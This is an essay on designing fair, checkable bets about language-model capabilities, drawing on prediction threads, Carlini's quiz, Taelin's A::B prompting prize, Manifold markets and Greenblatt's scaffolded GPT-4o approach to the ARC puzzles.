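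People can easily accept a plausible answer without checking it. Elsewhere in the thread, someone described a game in which two players take turns removing one pebble or two neighbouring pebbles from a 2 × 2 grid, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 wrongly said that the first player has a winning strategy. Another user later reported that GPT-4 "solves it fine now", but the answer they pasted contained the same mistake. A reply pointed out that the second player wins by mirroring the first player's moves.

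A question with a known but unexpected answer makes a stricter test. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) reports that Gary Smith asked an OpenAI model about a chess "variant" that left the game unchanged. After 28 seconds of "thinking", the model wrote 1,406 words that ended with encouragement to enjoy the unfamiliar dynamics. A judge marking for plausibility might have passed parts of this response, though the right answer was that nothing had changed. Such a test still needs terms that specify which model to use. When *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025) described a similar failure, a commenter objected that there were many GPT-5 models and that the ChatGPT default might not be the right one to judge.

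### Predictions with a checkable answer

Other predictions in the 2022 thread were about tasks where anyone can check the answer. One was that GPT-4 would be unable to multiply five-digit numbers and would get the middle digits wrong. When a user asked GPT-4 to work out 12,345 × 13,579 step by step, it gave 167,461,605 instead of the correct answer, 167,632,755. As predicted, the errors were in the middle, where five digits were wrong between the correct first three and the correct last one.

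Another user then got the correct answer with a sequence of three prompts. They told GPT-4 to:

1. multiply 13,579 by each digit of 12,345 separately;
2. check those results and add the right number of zeros to each;
3. add the results one at a time, in separate sentences.

The predictor had said that the claim would hold "even with the chain of thought", meaning even if the model wrote out its reasoning, but not if it could run a program. The three prompts are an elaborate form of chain of thought, so the prediction, read literally, was wrong. The best defence of it is that the user supplied the method, but GPT-4 did all of the arithmetic, and schoolchildren also have to be taught long multiplication. It seems fair to count this as a success if the claim is about whether any prompt can get the right answer, but it gives little reason to think that someone who simply typed in the problem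 would have got it.

A different commenter was 65% confident that GPT-4 would be unable to reverse short strings of English text. Days before its release, they restated the prediction more precisely, saying it would probably be unable to "consistently" reverse strings of 100 characters, "even using chain-of-thought or other fancy techniques". They wouldn't be particularly surprised if it managed 50 characters. They also accepted that the prediction would fail if GPT-4 could use tools, since it could then write a program to reverse the string.

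Bing then got all three of the original test prompts right, and the commenter wrote "Calling my prediction a miss." This was generous, because the example string had about 80 characters, not 100. Bing had also made two mistakes on another user's 76-character sentence, although GPT-4 got that sentence right in ChatGPT. A model that succeeds only 40% of the time would still get three in a row right about 6% of the time. Nobody had put a number on "consistently", so the commenter could have asked for longer strings or more trials.

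An answer can also be easy to check without showing much about the model. One person was 90% sure, later 80%, that GPT-4 would be unable to give the current date. OpenAI apparently put the date in the hidden instructions, GPT-4 repeated it, and the predictor conceded. Conceding was correct under the terms, but another participant had already said that a date feature added by hand would be "totally uninteresting".

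### "Always" and "no possible prompt"

The most sweeping claims in the thread were about whether GPT-4 could help improve AI. One commenter predicted that if people asked GPT-4 how to improve itself, it would "always (10/10)" suggest things that an AI researcher considered very unlikely to work. The commenter also predicted that if OpenAI published a paper about GPT-4, no possible prompt would get GPT-4 to suggest meaningful improvements to it. The commenter was 95% confident in each prediction.

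Someone replied that words like "every" made the prediction overconfident, because a model that makes enough suggestions will eventually produce a useful one. The original commenter explained that "10/10" meant ten outputs, all of them bad, and then softened all the absolute statements from 100% to 99.5%. They reasoned that if fewer than one idea in 200 was valuable, the model wouldn't be worth using for ideas.

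The numbers are consistent. If one idea in 200 is good, ten ideas will all be bad with probability 0.995^10, or 95%. With a thousand ideas, there is a 99% chance that at least one is good, so the reply about repeated sampling is correct. But somebody would have to read the thousand ideas and recognise the good one. The commenter's revised claim accounts for that work, so it is a better claim about usefulness than the original.

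This prediction is hard to test, though. Even if one idea in 50 were good, a batch of ten would contain no good ideas 82% of the time, so ten bad ideas are weak evidence that the true rate is below one in 200. To be reasonably confident of that, a researcher would have to reject about 600 ideas in a row. The result would also depend on which researcher judged the ideas. Another commenter pointed out that the literature contains plenty of obvious ideas that nobody has tried because they cost too much, and that a researcher would say some of these might work.

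The claim about possible prompts is harder to defend, because a user could write an improvement into the prompt and ask GPT-4 to repeat it. Unless the terms forbid that, the claim is false for any model that can copy text.

### Marcus's examples and the next model

Alexander took the image bet because newer language models kept passing the easy questions Marcus had used against older ones. This pattern suggested that lists of failures were poor evidence of what the next model couldn't do, though in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander didn't claim that it proved Marcus wrong about whether the models had real understanding.

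Alexander's evidence depended on his own grading, and he had left GPT-3's score on Marcus's nine old prompts as a range because two of the answers were debatable. In one of them, GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", the most likely language of someone from New Jersey. Alexander replied that Americans don't normally announce that they speak fluent English, so anyone who mentions a language probably means a different one. The grade therefore depends on whether the prompt is treated as a logic problem, in which case "Spanish" is wrong, or as a real sentence to continue, in which case it's quite a good guess.

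When Alexander reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3's answer was English. For a question about keys left in a bar, it took two rewordings to get the answer that they were still there. He rightly kept these retries out of his score, since they are evidence for a different claim. He then retried six of Marcus's GPT-3 failures and scored the new version at 4.5. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-3's answer was that this would normally be inappropriate, but that the lawyer might be able to justify it.

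After GPT-4 came out, someone gave it all fifteen prompts and judged every answer correct. They had first told it to complete each prompt in 50 words or less and said that concise answers were better, so the test wasn't quite the same as Marcus's. A more serious worry was that the prompts had been on the internet for years, along with commentary on what was wrong with the earlier answers. GPT-4 might have been trained on them, and Marcus had warned against testing with well-known examples word for word.

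It's not clear how much this helped GPT-4. The published articles mostly contained the older models' bad answers, and training on those wouldn't obviously teach a model to give better ones. Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each prompt in his own test and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. The person who tested GPT-4 also reworded a couple of the prompts and said the model did just as well.

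With some puzzles, however, familiar wording clearly mattered. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements tested GPT-4 on Cheryl's birthday, a famous logic puzzle about deducing a date from what other people know. GPT-4 answered flawlessly with the original wording but made serious errors when incidental details were changed. The few rewordings of Marcus's prompts make it unlikely that memorisation explains all fifteen successes, but they are too few to rule it out for any particular one. New prompts kept private until the test would have avoided this problem.

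### Reasonable to whom, how often and compared with what

In the 2022 thread, people often judged their own predictions. One commenter gave 4 to 1 odds that GPT-4 would be unable to write limericks that "reliably rhyme and scan". When shown one of Bing's limericks, they agreed that it rhymed and scanned "well enough". They then ran their own tests, decided that the results were pretty good but didn't scan reliably, and counted the prediction as a win. The person who predicted failure at reversing strings also judged their own prediction, and conceded on little evidence. Both may have been honest, but a bet for money would have needed an independent judge.

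A prediction about what a model can do "reliably" also needs to specify a success rate. If six limericks in ten scan, a reader could fairly call the model either good at limericks or unreliable at them. One participant did set a threshold, predicting that GPT-4 would get no more than 90% on a "suitable battery" of questions where the logically correct answer conflicts with good advice, such as "Can you pat a wild grizzly bear?" (the intended answer is yes). But they didn't write the battery, and the score would depend largely on which questions were chosen.

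That example led to an argument about changing the question. Another participant thought "can" was ambiguous and tried "Is it possible to pat a wild grizzly bear?", which GPT-3 got right in two of ten attempts. When told to consider only logical possibility, GPT-3 got the bear question wrong in all ten attempts, but correctly said in four of five that an employer can discriminate by race. The person who proposed the test objected to adjusting a question until the model gets it right. The other participant replied that a test should make sense to people, and that reading "can" in its usual sense isn't a fault in the model. Clearing up an ambiguity seems fair even in a strict test, as long as both sides agree on the new wording before they see the answers.

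A standard such as "human-like" needs human answers to compare with. One commenter imagined a cheerful review of a café that mentions in passing that the place is "entirely full of bees", and predicted that a model's next review would leave out the bees, whereas a person's would mention them. GPT-3 did leave them out when the café had a neutral name. But other participants said they would also expect the next review to leave out the bees, because the first one sounded like a joke or an exaggeration. GPT-4 later wrote four reviews. The first didn't mention bees, but the other three did, including one that said they "added a unique touch". Read literally, the prediction was correct because it was about only the next review, but GPT-4 did use the detail in the later ones. Nobody asked a group of people to write the next review, so there was no way to tell which response was more human.

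A few extra lines in the chess prediction could have avoided all these problems. For example, they could have named a strong club player as judge and required at least eight of ten answers to the agreed prompt to contain a correct point with a reason. To compare GPT-4 with people, the judge could also mark ten answers from other club players, without knowing which answers were GPT-4's.

### Carlini's quiz

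In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini complains that confident people tend to make claims that nobody can refute, such as "AIs can never reason", rather than testable ones, such as that an AI will never beat a human at Go. For his own questions, he defines an "AI system" as one that may search the internet, run programs and use a calculator, as long as it gets no human input. Under that definition, the prediction about reversing strings would have had no chance of being right.

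Carlini's earlier quiz, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), left very little room for argument. Players see the exact question and enter a probability from 0 to 1 that GPT-4 answered it correctly. The quiz uses the launch version of GPT-4, so later updates can't change the result. Carlini had sorted the tasks into those GPT-4 could solve and those it couldn't, and players must accept his verdict, even on a task like drawing a US flag, where judges might disagree. A yes-or-no verdict also hides how often the model would succeed, and it applies only to the wording in the quiz.

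The quiz scores players by log loss, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability they gave to what happened. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.69. On Carlini's results page, the average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions and better only on the capital of France and a calculus problem. The average over all the questions was about 1.40, the same as giving what happened a probability of 25% every time.

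The clearest finding is that many players were far too sure of themselves. The results don't show that most players were wrong about most questions, because log loss penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer very heavily. A player who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. On the question about the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, the average loss was 2.22, which could happen if about a third of players were almost certain of the wrong answer and the rest were almost certain of the right one.

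Tic-tac-toe also shows what misled them. The blog post *chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* (2025) quotes Mollick comparing two of Carlini's questions. The first asks for the best next move in a game, and GPT-4 got it clearly wrong. The second sounds much harder because it asks for a complete web page that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly against the user, but GPT-4 wrote it on the first try. The average loss on the web page question was only 0.83.

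People tend to assume that anyone who can do a harder task can also do an easier one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people revise their expectations after seeing a model answer a question. A right answer to an easy question hardly changed what they expected on a hard one, but a wrong answer made them expect failure there too. This reasoning is sensible when judging people, but it would have led a player who saw GPT-4 miss the tic-tac-toe move to bet that it couldn't write the web page. It may also explain why GPT-3's answer that the sun has one eye seemed such strong evidence against it in 2020.

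People are probably better at forecasting AI in general than the quiz suggests. Carlini invited readers to send in questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses". If he chose his own questions the same way, players were bound to do worse on them than on ordinary tasks.

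## The A::B puzzle: a prize for any prompt and a market on one prompt

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted a puzzle on Twitter that he said "GPTs will NEVER solve". By GPTs he meant language models built on the transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-4 and nearly all its rivals. His prediction was as sweeping as any in the 2022 thread about GPT-4, but a short program can check the puzzle's answer, so nobody had to argue about what counted as a reasonable response. People argued instead about the prompt, the length of the puzzle and the settings.

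### How the puzzle works

The puzzle is called A::B and has four symbols: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. Taelin calls them tokens, which is confusing because a model reads text in tokens of a different kind. The player starts with a row of symbols and looks for two neighbours whose # signs face each other. If their letters match, the pair disappears, and if not, the two swap places. The example in Taelin's *GPTs dumb* starts with `B# A# #B #A B#`:

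1. `A# #B` swaps, which leaves `B# #B A# #A B#`.
2. `B# #B` disappears, which leaves `A# #A B#`.
3. `A# #A` disappears, which leaves `B#`.

The player stops when no # signs face each other. In his tweet, Taelin asked models to solve `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, which becomes `#A B# B#` after seven rewrites.

Solving a row takes no insight, but it is hard to make many small changes without a mistake. A row of 12 symbols needs at most 36 rewrites, because no two symbols meet twice and the worst case is six with the # on the right each meeting six with the # on the left. Taelin put the average for 12 symbols at six rewrites. For 20 symbols the maximum is 100. A model that gets each rewrite right 98.3% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will solve a row that needs six rewrites 90% of the time and one that needs 100 about 18% of the time. A bet on A::B therefore has to specify the row length,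 which Taelin's tweet left out.

### $10,000 for any working prompt

Taelin offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong. The rules in Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* made this an any-prompt bet with limits on almost everything else:

| Term | What the rules required |
|---|---|
| Task | Random rows of 12 symbols |
| Pass mark | 45 of 50 rows |
| Prompt | Anything up to 8,000 tokens, including papers, code and worked examples |
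| Answer | Up to 32,000 tokens, from a single call to the model |
| Model | Any transformer model already open to the public |
| Not allowed | Training on the puzzle, internet access, running code |

The single call ruled out scaffolds that query a model many times and combine the results.

At first, entrants could send in prompts publicly or by private message. Taelin then switched to a hash commitment. A hash function turns a text into a short string. Anyone with the text can compute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find another text that produces the same string. Entrants posted the hash of their prompt, along with the model and temperature, and kept the prompt secret until deadline day. Others could then hash the revealed prompt to confirm that it was written by the date of the post and hadn't changed since. The earliest hash that matched a working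 prompt would win.

This protected entrants from having their ideas copied, but not from an unfair test. Taelin planned to publish his evaluation program only after the deadline. He could have posted a hash of the 50 test rows at the start, which would have proved that he hadn't picked awkward ones after seeing the prompts.

Taelin lost quickly. According to the newsletter *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the best models reached only 10% at first, but entrants passed 90% within 48 hours. Bob, who posts as futuristfrog, won. In his final update, Taelin concedes that someone has beaten the challenge but doesn't give Bob's score or model.

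Because the rules admitted only models that were already public, the whole improvement came from better prompts and from choosing among existing models. If the newsletter's figures are right, the elicitation gap was about 80 percentage points, and Taelin had mistaken the low end of that gap for the models' limit. People can make the opposite mistake when a model succeeds. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly*, a 2026 essay about an AI solution to an open mathematics problem, argues that such a success may come from better elicitation, and that showing the models have improved requires showing that earlier ones couldn't do it. A mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the solution to that problem.

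### Seven symbols or twelve

The row in Taelin's tweet had seven symbols and the rows in his challenge had twelve, so people accused him of changing the terms. He replied that the seven-symbol row was only an example and apologised to anyone who had taken it as the challenge. He also admitted that his original statement was "absolutely wrong", since GPTs could obviously solve rows of seven. There are only 16,384 such rows, compared with about 16.8 million rows of twelve. He argued that someone could put all the answers for rows of seven in a prompt, though they wouldn't fit in the 8,000 tokens he allowed.

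Taelin's critics had read the tweet in the natural way. He told people to show "this prompt" to anyone who believed in GPTs, adding "Try it!", and the prompt ended with that one row. But Taelin was right that solving one row doesn't show that a model can solve the puzzle in general. The prize's written terms specified twelve symbols, so the argument was about whether the tweet was wrong, not about who should be paid.

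Taelin also wrote that no GPT would ever solve rows of 20 symbols without running code. He wasn't confident that nobody would solve rows of 12, the length he had chosen to give entrants a fair chance. Bob's win didn't disprove his claim about 20 symbols, but it was strong evidence against the tweet's claim that GPTs have "0 reasoning capabilities" outside their training data.

### The $2,500 prize for the cheapest prompt

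A smaller prize, $2,500 for the prompt that solved the puzzle at the lowest cost, caused far more trouble than the main one. Entrants ran Taelin's evaluator on 12 rows of varying difficulty, needed at least 10 correct answers, and reported the cost of the run.

Even the pass mark confused people. Ten out of twelve is 83%, but the main prize required 90%. When someone commented that only one prompt submitted in time had reached 90%, an entrant wondered whether they had misunderstood the goal.

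An entry by IronChariot scored 8. It got only one row wrong, but on three others the model hit its output limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing. If it had answered those three correctly, it would have scored 11 and passed. Under the rules, entrants were responsible for checking their model's output limit and a missing answer counted as a miss, so the entry deserved to fail. But the result is weak evidence about whether the model could do the puzzle with a higher output limit.

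Taelin gave the prize to an entrant called choltha, whose run on Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, cost $2.76. The prompt choltha revealed didn't match the hash at first, probably because of blank lines before or after the text. Hash functions are meant to be this sensitive so that entrants can't make small edits after the deadline, but this means entrants need to commit to an exact file. After choltha posted the raw text, a rival entrant wrote "Congrats you won!" As choltha acknowledged, the prompt was essentially the work of another participant, aniemerg.

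Another entrant, ismellpillows, had a cheaper prompt, which got 11 of 12 rows right with GPT-4 for $1.85. They had posted its hash before the deadline but the test results afterwards, and choltha argued that this was too late. In reply, ismellpillows quoted a rule giving the prize to the cheapest prompt "among all submitted by Wednesday", which set no deadline for running the test. On that wording, ismellpillows seems to have had the better claim. But entrants also had a later deadline for revealing their prompts, and the two disagreed about who had revealed theirs first. In the end ismellpillows congratulated choltha and said they weren't arguing over the money. "Submitted" could mean posting the hash, revealing the prompt or reporting the result, and the terms needed a separate deadline for each.

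The last dispute was over an entry that listed its model as ChatGPT and its temperature as "standard". When choltha tested the prompt, it failed. The entrant said it worked in ChatGPT and posted an example, but the row in the example was already in its final form, so the right answer was to leave it unchanged. The entrant then posted a harder example, and choltha noticed that ChatGPT had used its code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The rules barred this because a program makes the puzzle trivial. The entrant hadn't known, and asked whether the prompt itself could contain code. Another participant thought it could, as long as nothing ran it. Specifying a model with no tools would have avoided the problem, since ChatGPT comes with tools its users may not notice.

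### A market on the original wording

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the play-money prediction market Manifold hosted a much narrower bet, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*. The tester had to use the prompt from Taelin's tweet and change only the row, which had to have at least 20 symbols. The rules barred GPT-5 from using tools, and the market would be void if GPT-5 had a built-in code interpreter that nobody could turn off.

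This is a fixed-prompt bet, but the exact form of the prompt needed clarifying. A trader asked whether GPT-5 would be given the picture in the tweet or the text inside it, and the market's creator chose the text. The creator also mentioned that the original contained tabs that Manifold couldn't display. The terms required an "identical" prompt, so a tester who copied it from the market page would have broken them.

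The terms were vaguer about the result. GPT-5 had to solve the puzzles "with good consistency", in the creator's judgement, with no stated number of rows or pass mark. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* shows that more precise terms take little effort. It uses a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10, and whoever reaches 30 wins. The creator promised to use a published prompt, play 20 games with random moves, and require GPT-5 to avoid needlessly handing over a win in at least 90% of them. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* uses new problems from the programming site Project Euler. It allows three attempts per problem and three hours of computing, and doesn't count answers cut off by network errors.

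Traders put the chance that GPT-5 would solve A::B at 79%. Some thought the fixed wording made a big difference. One reported that Opus had already solved the puzzle. Another, who had read the solution, called it "comically long and verbose" and doubted that GPT-5 could solve it with only the original description.

A yes in this market would also refute Taelin's claim about rows of 20, but a no would refute very little. Comparing the market directly with the $10,000 challenge would not show how much the prompt mattered, because the market also changed the length of the rows.

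### The best prompt anyone can find, or 300 words

Two other Manifold markets had opposite rules on how much help a prompt may give. *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve* was a bet on whether, at the end of 2024, there would still be a simple reasoning task that most people could do and no leading language model could. The models would get "the best prompt anyone can find", limited only by how much text they could read at once. The creator argued that this was fair because people would get an hour of private training from an expert. Neither side could use tools beyond something to write on.

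The creator described a proper test, in which experts would train a sample of people, give each person five problems, and count the task if at least half the people solved three or more. A model would also need to solve three out of five. But the creator didn't expect anyone to run this test. One trader objected that solving three out of five doesn't amount to being able to do something in practice. The trader's company had tried using a language model to interpret date ranges, and it was right at most 80% of the time, but they needed 99%.

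The bigger difficulty is that neither answer can be proved. For a yes, someone has to find a task that every model fails with every prompt, and no number of failed attempts proves that. For a no, some model has to be able to do every task that most people can do, which testing can't prove either. The creator planned to wait a few weeks if there was any doubt and then decide. But the creator also held a bet on no, which made one trader reluctant to take part. Traders put the chance of a yes at 95%.

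Manifold's *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025* was much stricter. Lonpos is a puzzle in which the player fits pieces made of joined beads into a pyramid. For the market to resolve yes, somebody had to post a prompt of fewer than 300 words that got a model to produce a correct solution, and other people had to be able to get the same result with it. The prompt couldn't list the shape of every piece, describe the board in detail, or tell the model to write a program that tries all the combinations. The creator wanted to make sure the model did the reasoning, and compared the prompt to explaining the game to a child with a few words and a picture.

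These limits stop the user from solving the puzzle for the model, but they also change what the bet measures. A child has the pieces in hand, while a model that can't be given a list of them has to recognise them in a photograph or remember them, so it could fail because of poor image recognition rather than poor reasoning. The limits bar the user from asking for a brute-force program, but they don't clearly bar the model from writing one unprompted.

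Traders put the chance of a yes in this market at only 5%. The market would resolve as no if nobody posted a working prompt, and play money gives people far less reason to look for one than a $10,000 prize does. The low price could mean traders thought the task was too hard, or that they didn't expect anyone to try.

### Whether the prompt did the reasoning

The Lonpos rules reflect a common objection to any-prompt bets, that a sufficiently detailed prompt supplies the reasoning and leaves the model only routine steps. The A::B entries did contain a lot of help. In *A::B prompting challenge*, mmasias (2024) posted a prompt that tells the model to translate the symbols into single letters and do all the rewriting in those. In *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, cschubiner replaced some of the # signs with % and warned that `A# B#` is not a pair to rewrite. A trader on Manifold suspected that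 models struggled with the original symbols partly because of how software splits them into tokens. When the trader used four plain letters and added some instructions, GPT-4 made only one mistake, but it made the answer wrong.

For A::B, help of this kind reveals very little, because the original puzzle already states the whole method. The model only has to carry out the method, but Taelin believed GPTs would never be able to perform such "long symbolic manipulations". An 8,000-token prompt can't hold the answers to 16.8 million rows, so the model had to do the rewriting itself on rows that the prompt's author had never seen. Using random rows is also a version of Harding and Sharadin's test, in which the answer has to change when the question does.

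The results also depended heavily on the model. In the contest for the cheapest prompt, choltha spent a long time trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, to reach 10 out of 12, but it kept making mistakes. Another participant's prompt laid out the procedure as a computer program with a worked example, but the Mixtral models still made rewrites that the rules don't allow. If the prompts had supplied the reasoning, weaker models should have succeeded too.

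The objection is stronger against what people might conclude from the win. Taelin tweeted that most children could read the puzzle, learn it and solve it in a minute. A model that needs a carefully engineered prompt hasn't matched that, because a person had to work out where it was going wrong and find a way around it. The objection would also be decisive for a task where finding the method is the whole difficulty. If a Lonpos prompt said where to put each piece, a correct solution would show only that the model can follow directions.

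Some recent successes needed prompts that gave the model almost no method. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI got GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture by telling it not to give up. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic researchers' prompts to Claude Mythos, which mostly urge it to aim for something worth publishing. One of the researchers explained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Encouragement like this can decide an any-prompt bet even though it doesn't contain the proof.

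Another way to keep the answer out of the prompt is to recruit people who don't know it. Filan's *My unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026) invited people to get Claude to do his Ancient Greek homework correctly, but excluded anyone who had studied Greek or knew what mistakes Claude Opus 4.6 was making. Participants could use almost any method, and one got permission to have Claude teach them enough Greek to check its work. Another spent two hours trying, then learned the answer, and still couldn't design a scaffold that would work on similar problems. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, Filan summarized the outcome as "Opus 4.7 one-shots it, nothing else worked."

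## GPT-4o on the ARC puzzles: whether the surrounding program counts

Taelin's single-call rule kept scaffolds out of his contest. Two months later Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attempted a different set of puzzles, ARC, with a scaffold that queried GPT-4o thousands of times and kept the best answers. Traders who had bet on the ARC puzzles disagreed about whether to credit the model or Greenblatt with solving them.

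The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, also called ARC-AGI), which the researcher François Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems rather than memory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured cells, usually three, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

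### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes how he used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. He didn't ask it for the finished grid. He asked for a Python program that would carry out the hidden rule, because his script could run a program on the example pairs and see whether it worked. For each puzzle, the method went as follows:

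1. The script turned the grids into images and several kinds of text, including lists of where each colour appeared and which cells changed.
2. It put them in a prompt of about 30,000 tokens with worked examples that Greenblatt had written by hand. He used one set of examples for puzzles where the grid changes size and another for the rest.
3. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule and wrote a program. The script sampled about 5,000 of these.
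4. The script ran every program on the example pairs and picked the 12 that came closest to the right output.
5. It showed GPT-4o what each of the 12 had produced and asked for a corrected version, sampling about 3,000 corrections in all.
6. The programs that got every example right then "voted" with their outputs for the new grid, and the script submitted the three most popular answers.

ARC's original rules allowed three answers per puzzle. With only two, Greenblatt's score would have dropped by two points.

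Greenblatt's method was best-of-n with a fair way of selecting the answer. His script chose using only the example pairs, which any human solver would also have, whereas pass@k relies on an oracle that knows the correct answer.

The method solved 50 of 100 puzzles from ARC's public evaluation set. Greenblatt had tuned it on other puzzles. It took him about six days, and each version did better than the one before:

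| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | about 8,160 | 50% |

With the best prompt and no corrections, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so the score for k programs was roughly 34 + 3 × log₂(k ÷ 2,048) per cent. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the score would pass 100%, but Greenblatt used it to measure how much his other improvements helped. He estimated that, without the correction step, reaching 50% would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first.

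*Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation set when ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC contests, asked it for answers directly with little prompt engineering. The elicitation gap was therefore about 40 points, and a bet on "GPT-4o's ARC score" could have been settled at almost any value in that range.

Greenblatt also made a mistake that bettors should watch for. He compared his 50% on the public puzzles with a previous record of 34%, which an older system had earned on a private set. Commenters pointed out that the older system had scored about 52% on the public set. Greenblatt agreed and wrote that he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known. He thought it reasonably likely that the older system had been tuned too closely to the public puzzles, but the only like-for-like comparison available showed no improvement.

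### The market on 50% in 2024

The Manifold market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, which was already open, would resolve yes if somebody publicly demonstrated GPT-4 or Claude Opus solving at least half of the ARC questions that year. Greenblatt's result was exactly 50%, which met these terms but not the title's threshold of more than 50%. One trader thought he needed another point, while a second thought the market should already have resolved yes. With only 100 puzzles, the standard error was five points, so the method's true score could easily have been 45% or 55%.

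The longer argument was about the script. A trader on the No side called the result impressive but said that the terms mentioned only the models and "nothing about assisting scripts". The trader would have accepted text versions of the grids, very detailed prompts and several tries with feedback on mistakes, but not a program that chose the best 12 attempts by calculation, built new prompts from them and sampled 3,000 more. In the trader's view, a person had devised the strategy and coded it, and only the person could adapt if ARC switched to seven-sided grids.

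Greenblatt's account of his script gives this side some support. He discarded any answer identical to the test input, because no ARC puzzle has such an answer, and he reported that this mattered more than one might think. A person, not GPT-4o, had noticed that pattern in the benchmark's answers and put it in the script.

A trader on the Yes side replied that neither GPT-4o nor the script could have solved the puzzles alone. Greenblatt himself makes a stronger version of this argument, that picking the best of 6,000 programs works only if the model's guesses are already close to the right program, and that 6,000 random Python programs would fail. The script also contained no solutions, so GPT-4o had to find the different rule behind each puzzle.

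ARC Prize's tests help show how much the model contributed. ARC Prize retested the winner of ARC's 2020 contest, a program that used no language model. It scored 39% on the public evaluation set, just behind the 42% that ARC Prize measured for Greenblatt's system. On a newer "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, the 2020 program scored only 17%, while Greenblatt's system scored 43%. The two systems differ in many ways, but the 2020 program evidently didn't carry over well to new puzzles without a good model.

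Both sides were right about different claims, as Cammarata and Davis had been about GPT-3 and nonsense questions. GPT-4o did not solve half the puzzles when someone simply asked it to, but a skilled person could build a system around it that solved about half. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a complex enough scaffold makes a new model, which favours the No side, since the model that scored 50% would then be GPT-4o plus Greenblatt's script. But the trader's own line was hard to defend, because letting a person read the failures and send them back to the model isn't obviously less help than letting a program do it.

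### The creator's rule and the likely answer

The market's creator relied on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which ranked Greenblatt's system alongside models that ARC Prize had queried directly. The creator reasoned that because the leaderboard "clearly accepts" hybrid systems, the market did too. A trader objected that ARC Prize was deciding which systems to rank, while the market was about what GPT-4 or Opus could do. The objection is logically sound, but the creator had already told traders that such systems would count, and at least one trader had bet on that basis.

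Some traders wanted to cancel the market and return everyone's stake. The creator appeared to endorse this by liking a comment, then explained that the like was an accident. Another trader suggested resolving at 75%, which Manifold permits, and later leaned towards 85%. Nobody proposed a way to calculate the figure, and a partial payout would not have settled the disagreement, which was about what a sentence meant. Cancelling would have been fairer, but it would have penalised the traders who had asked for the rule and relied on the answer, so keeping to the leaderboard was the best of the three choices.

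Under that rule, the market should have resolved no on the leaderboard's figures, whether or not scripts counted. A copy of the market page from before the deadline shows the chance of a yes at 28%, with Greenblatt's system at 42% on the leaderboard and GPT-4o alone at 9%. Another system had passed 50% by the end of the 2024 contest. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) credits Jeremy Berman with 53.6%, but he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the market covered only GPT-4 and Opus. The only argument for yes was to accept Greenblatt's own 100-puzzle test as the "public demonstration".

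Greenblatt's score fell from 50% to 42%, probably mostly because of a smaller computing budget. ARC Prize reported that he generated 2,048 programs per puzzle for the leaderboard, about a quarter as many as before. If the score drops three points each time the number of programs is halved, this reduction would lower it from 50% to 44%. This is only a rough check, because the three-point rule comes from runs without the correction step, but it suggests that a trader on this market was betting partly on how much computing somebody would pay for.

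### Separate tracks with separate limits

ARC Prize deals with the problem by running separate tracks and publishing the limits of each. When the 2024 prize competition opened, ARC Prize explained that entrants could use one P100 graphics processor for up to 12 hours, with no internet access. That ruled out GPT-4 and Claude, which run on their companies' servers. The internet ban kept the private puzzles secret, and the computing limit made entrants find efficient methods. Without the computing limit, ARC Prize argued, someone with a data centre could solve ARC by trying huge numbers of simple programs.

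On the public leaderboard, entrants could use the internet and any model. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman gives the limits as 12 hours and $10,000 in model fees for 500 puzzles, or $20 each. His system needed far fewer samples than Greenblatt's, with a maximum of 500 programs per puzzle. It had Claude write programs, then create new ones from the best of them over several rounds. ARC Prize measured the same model at 14% without the scaffold.

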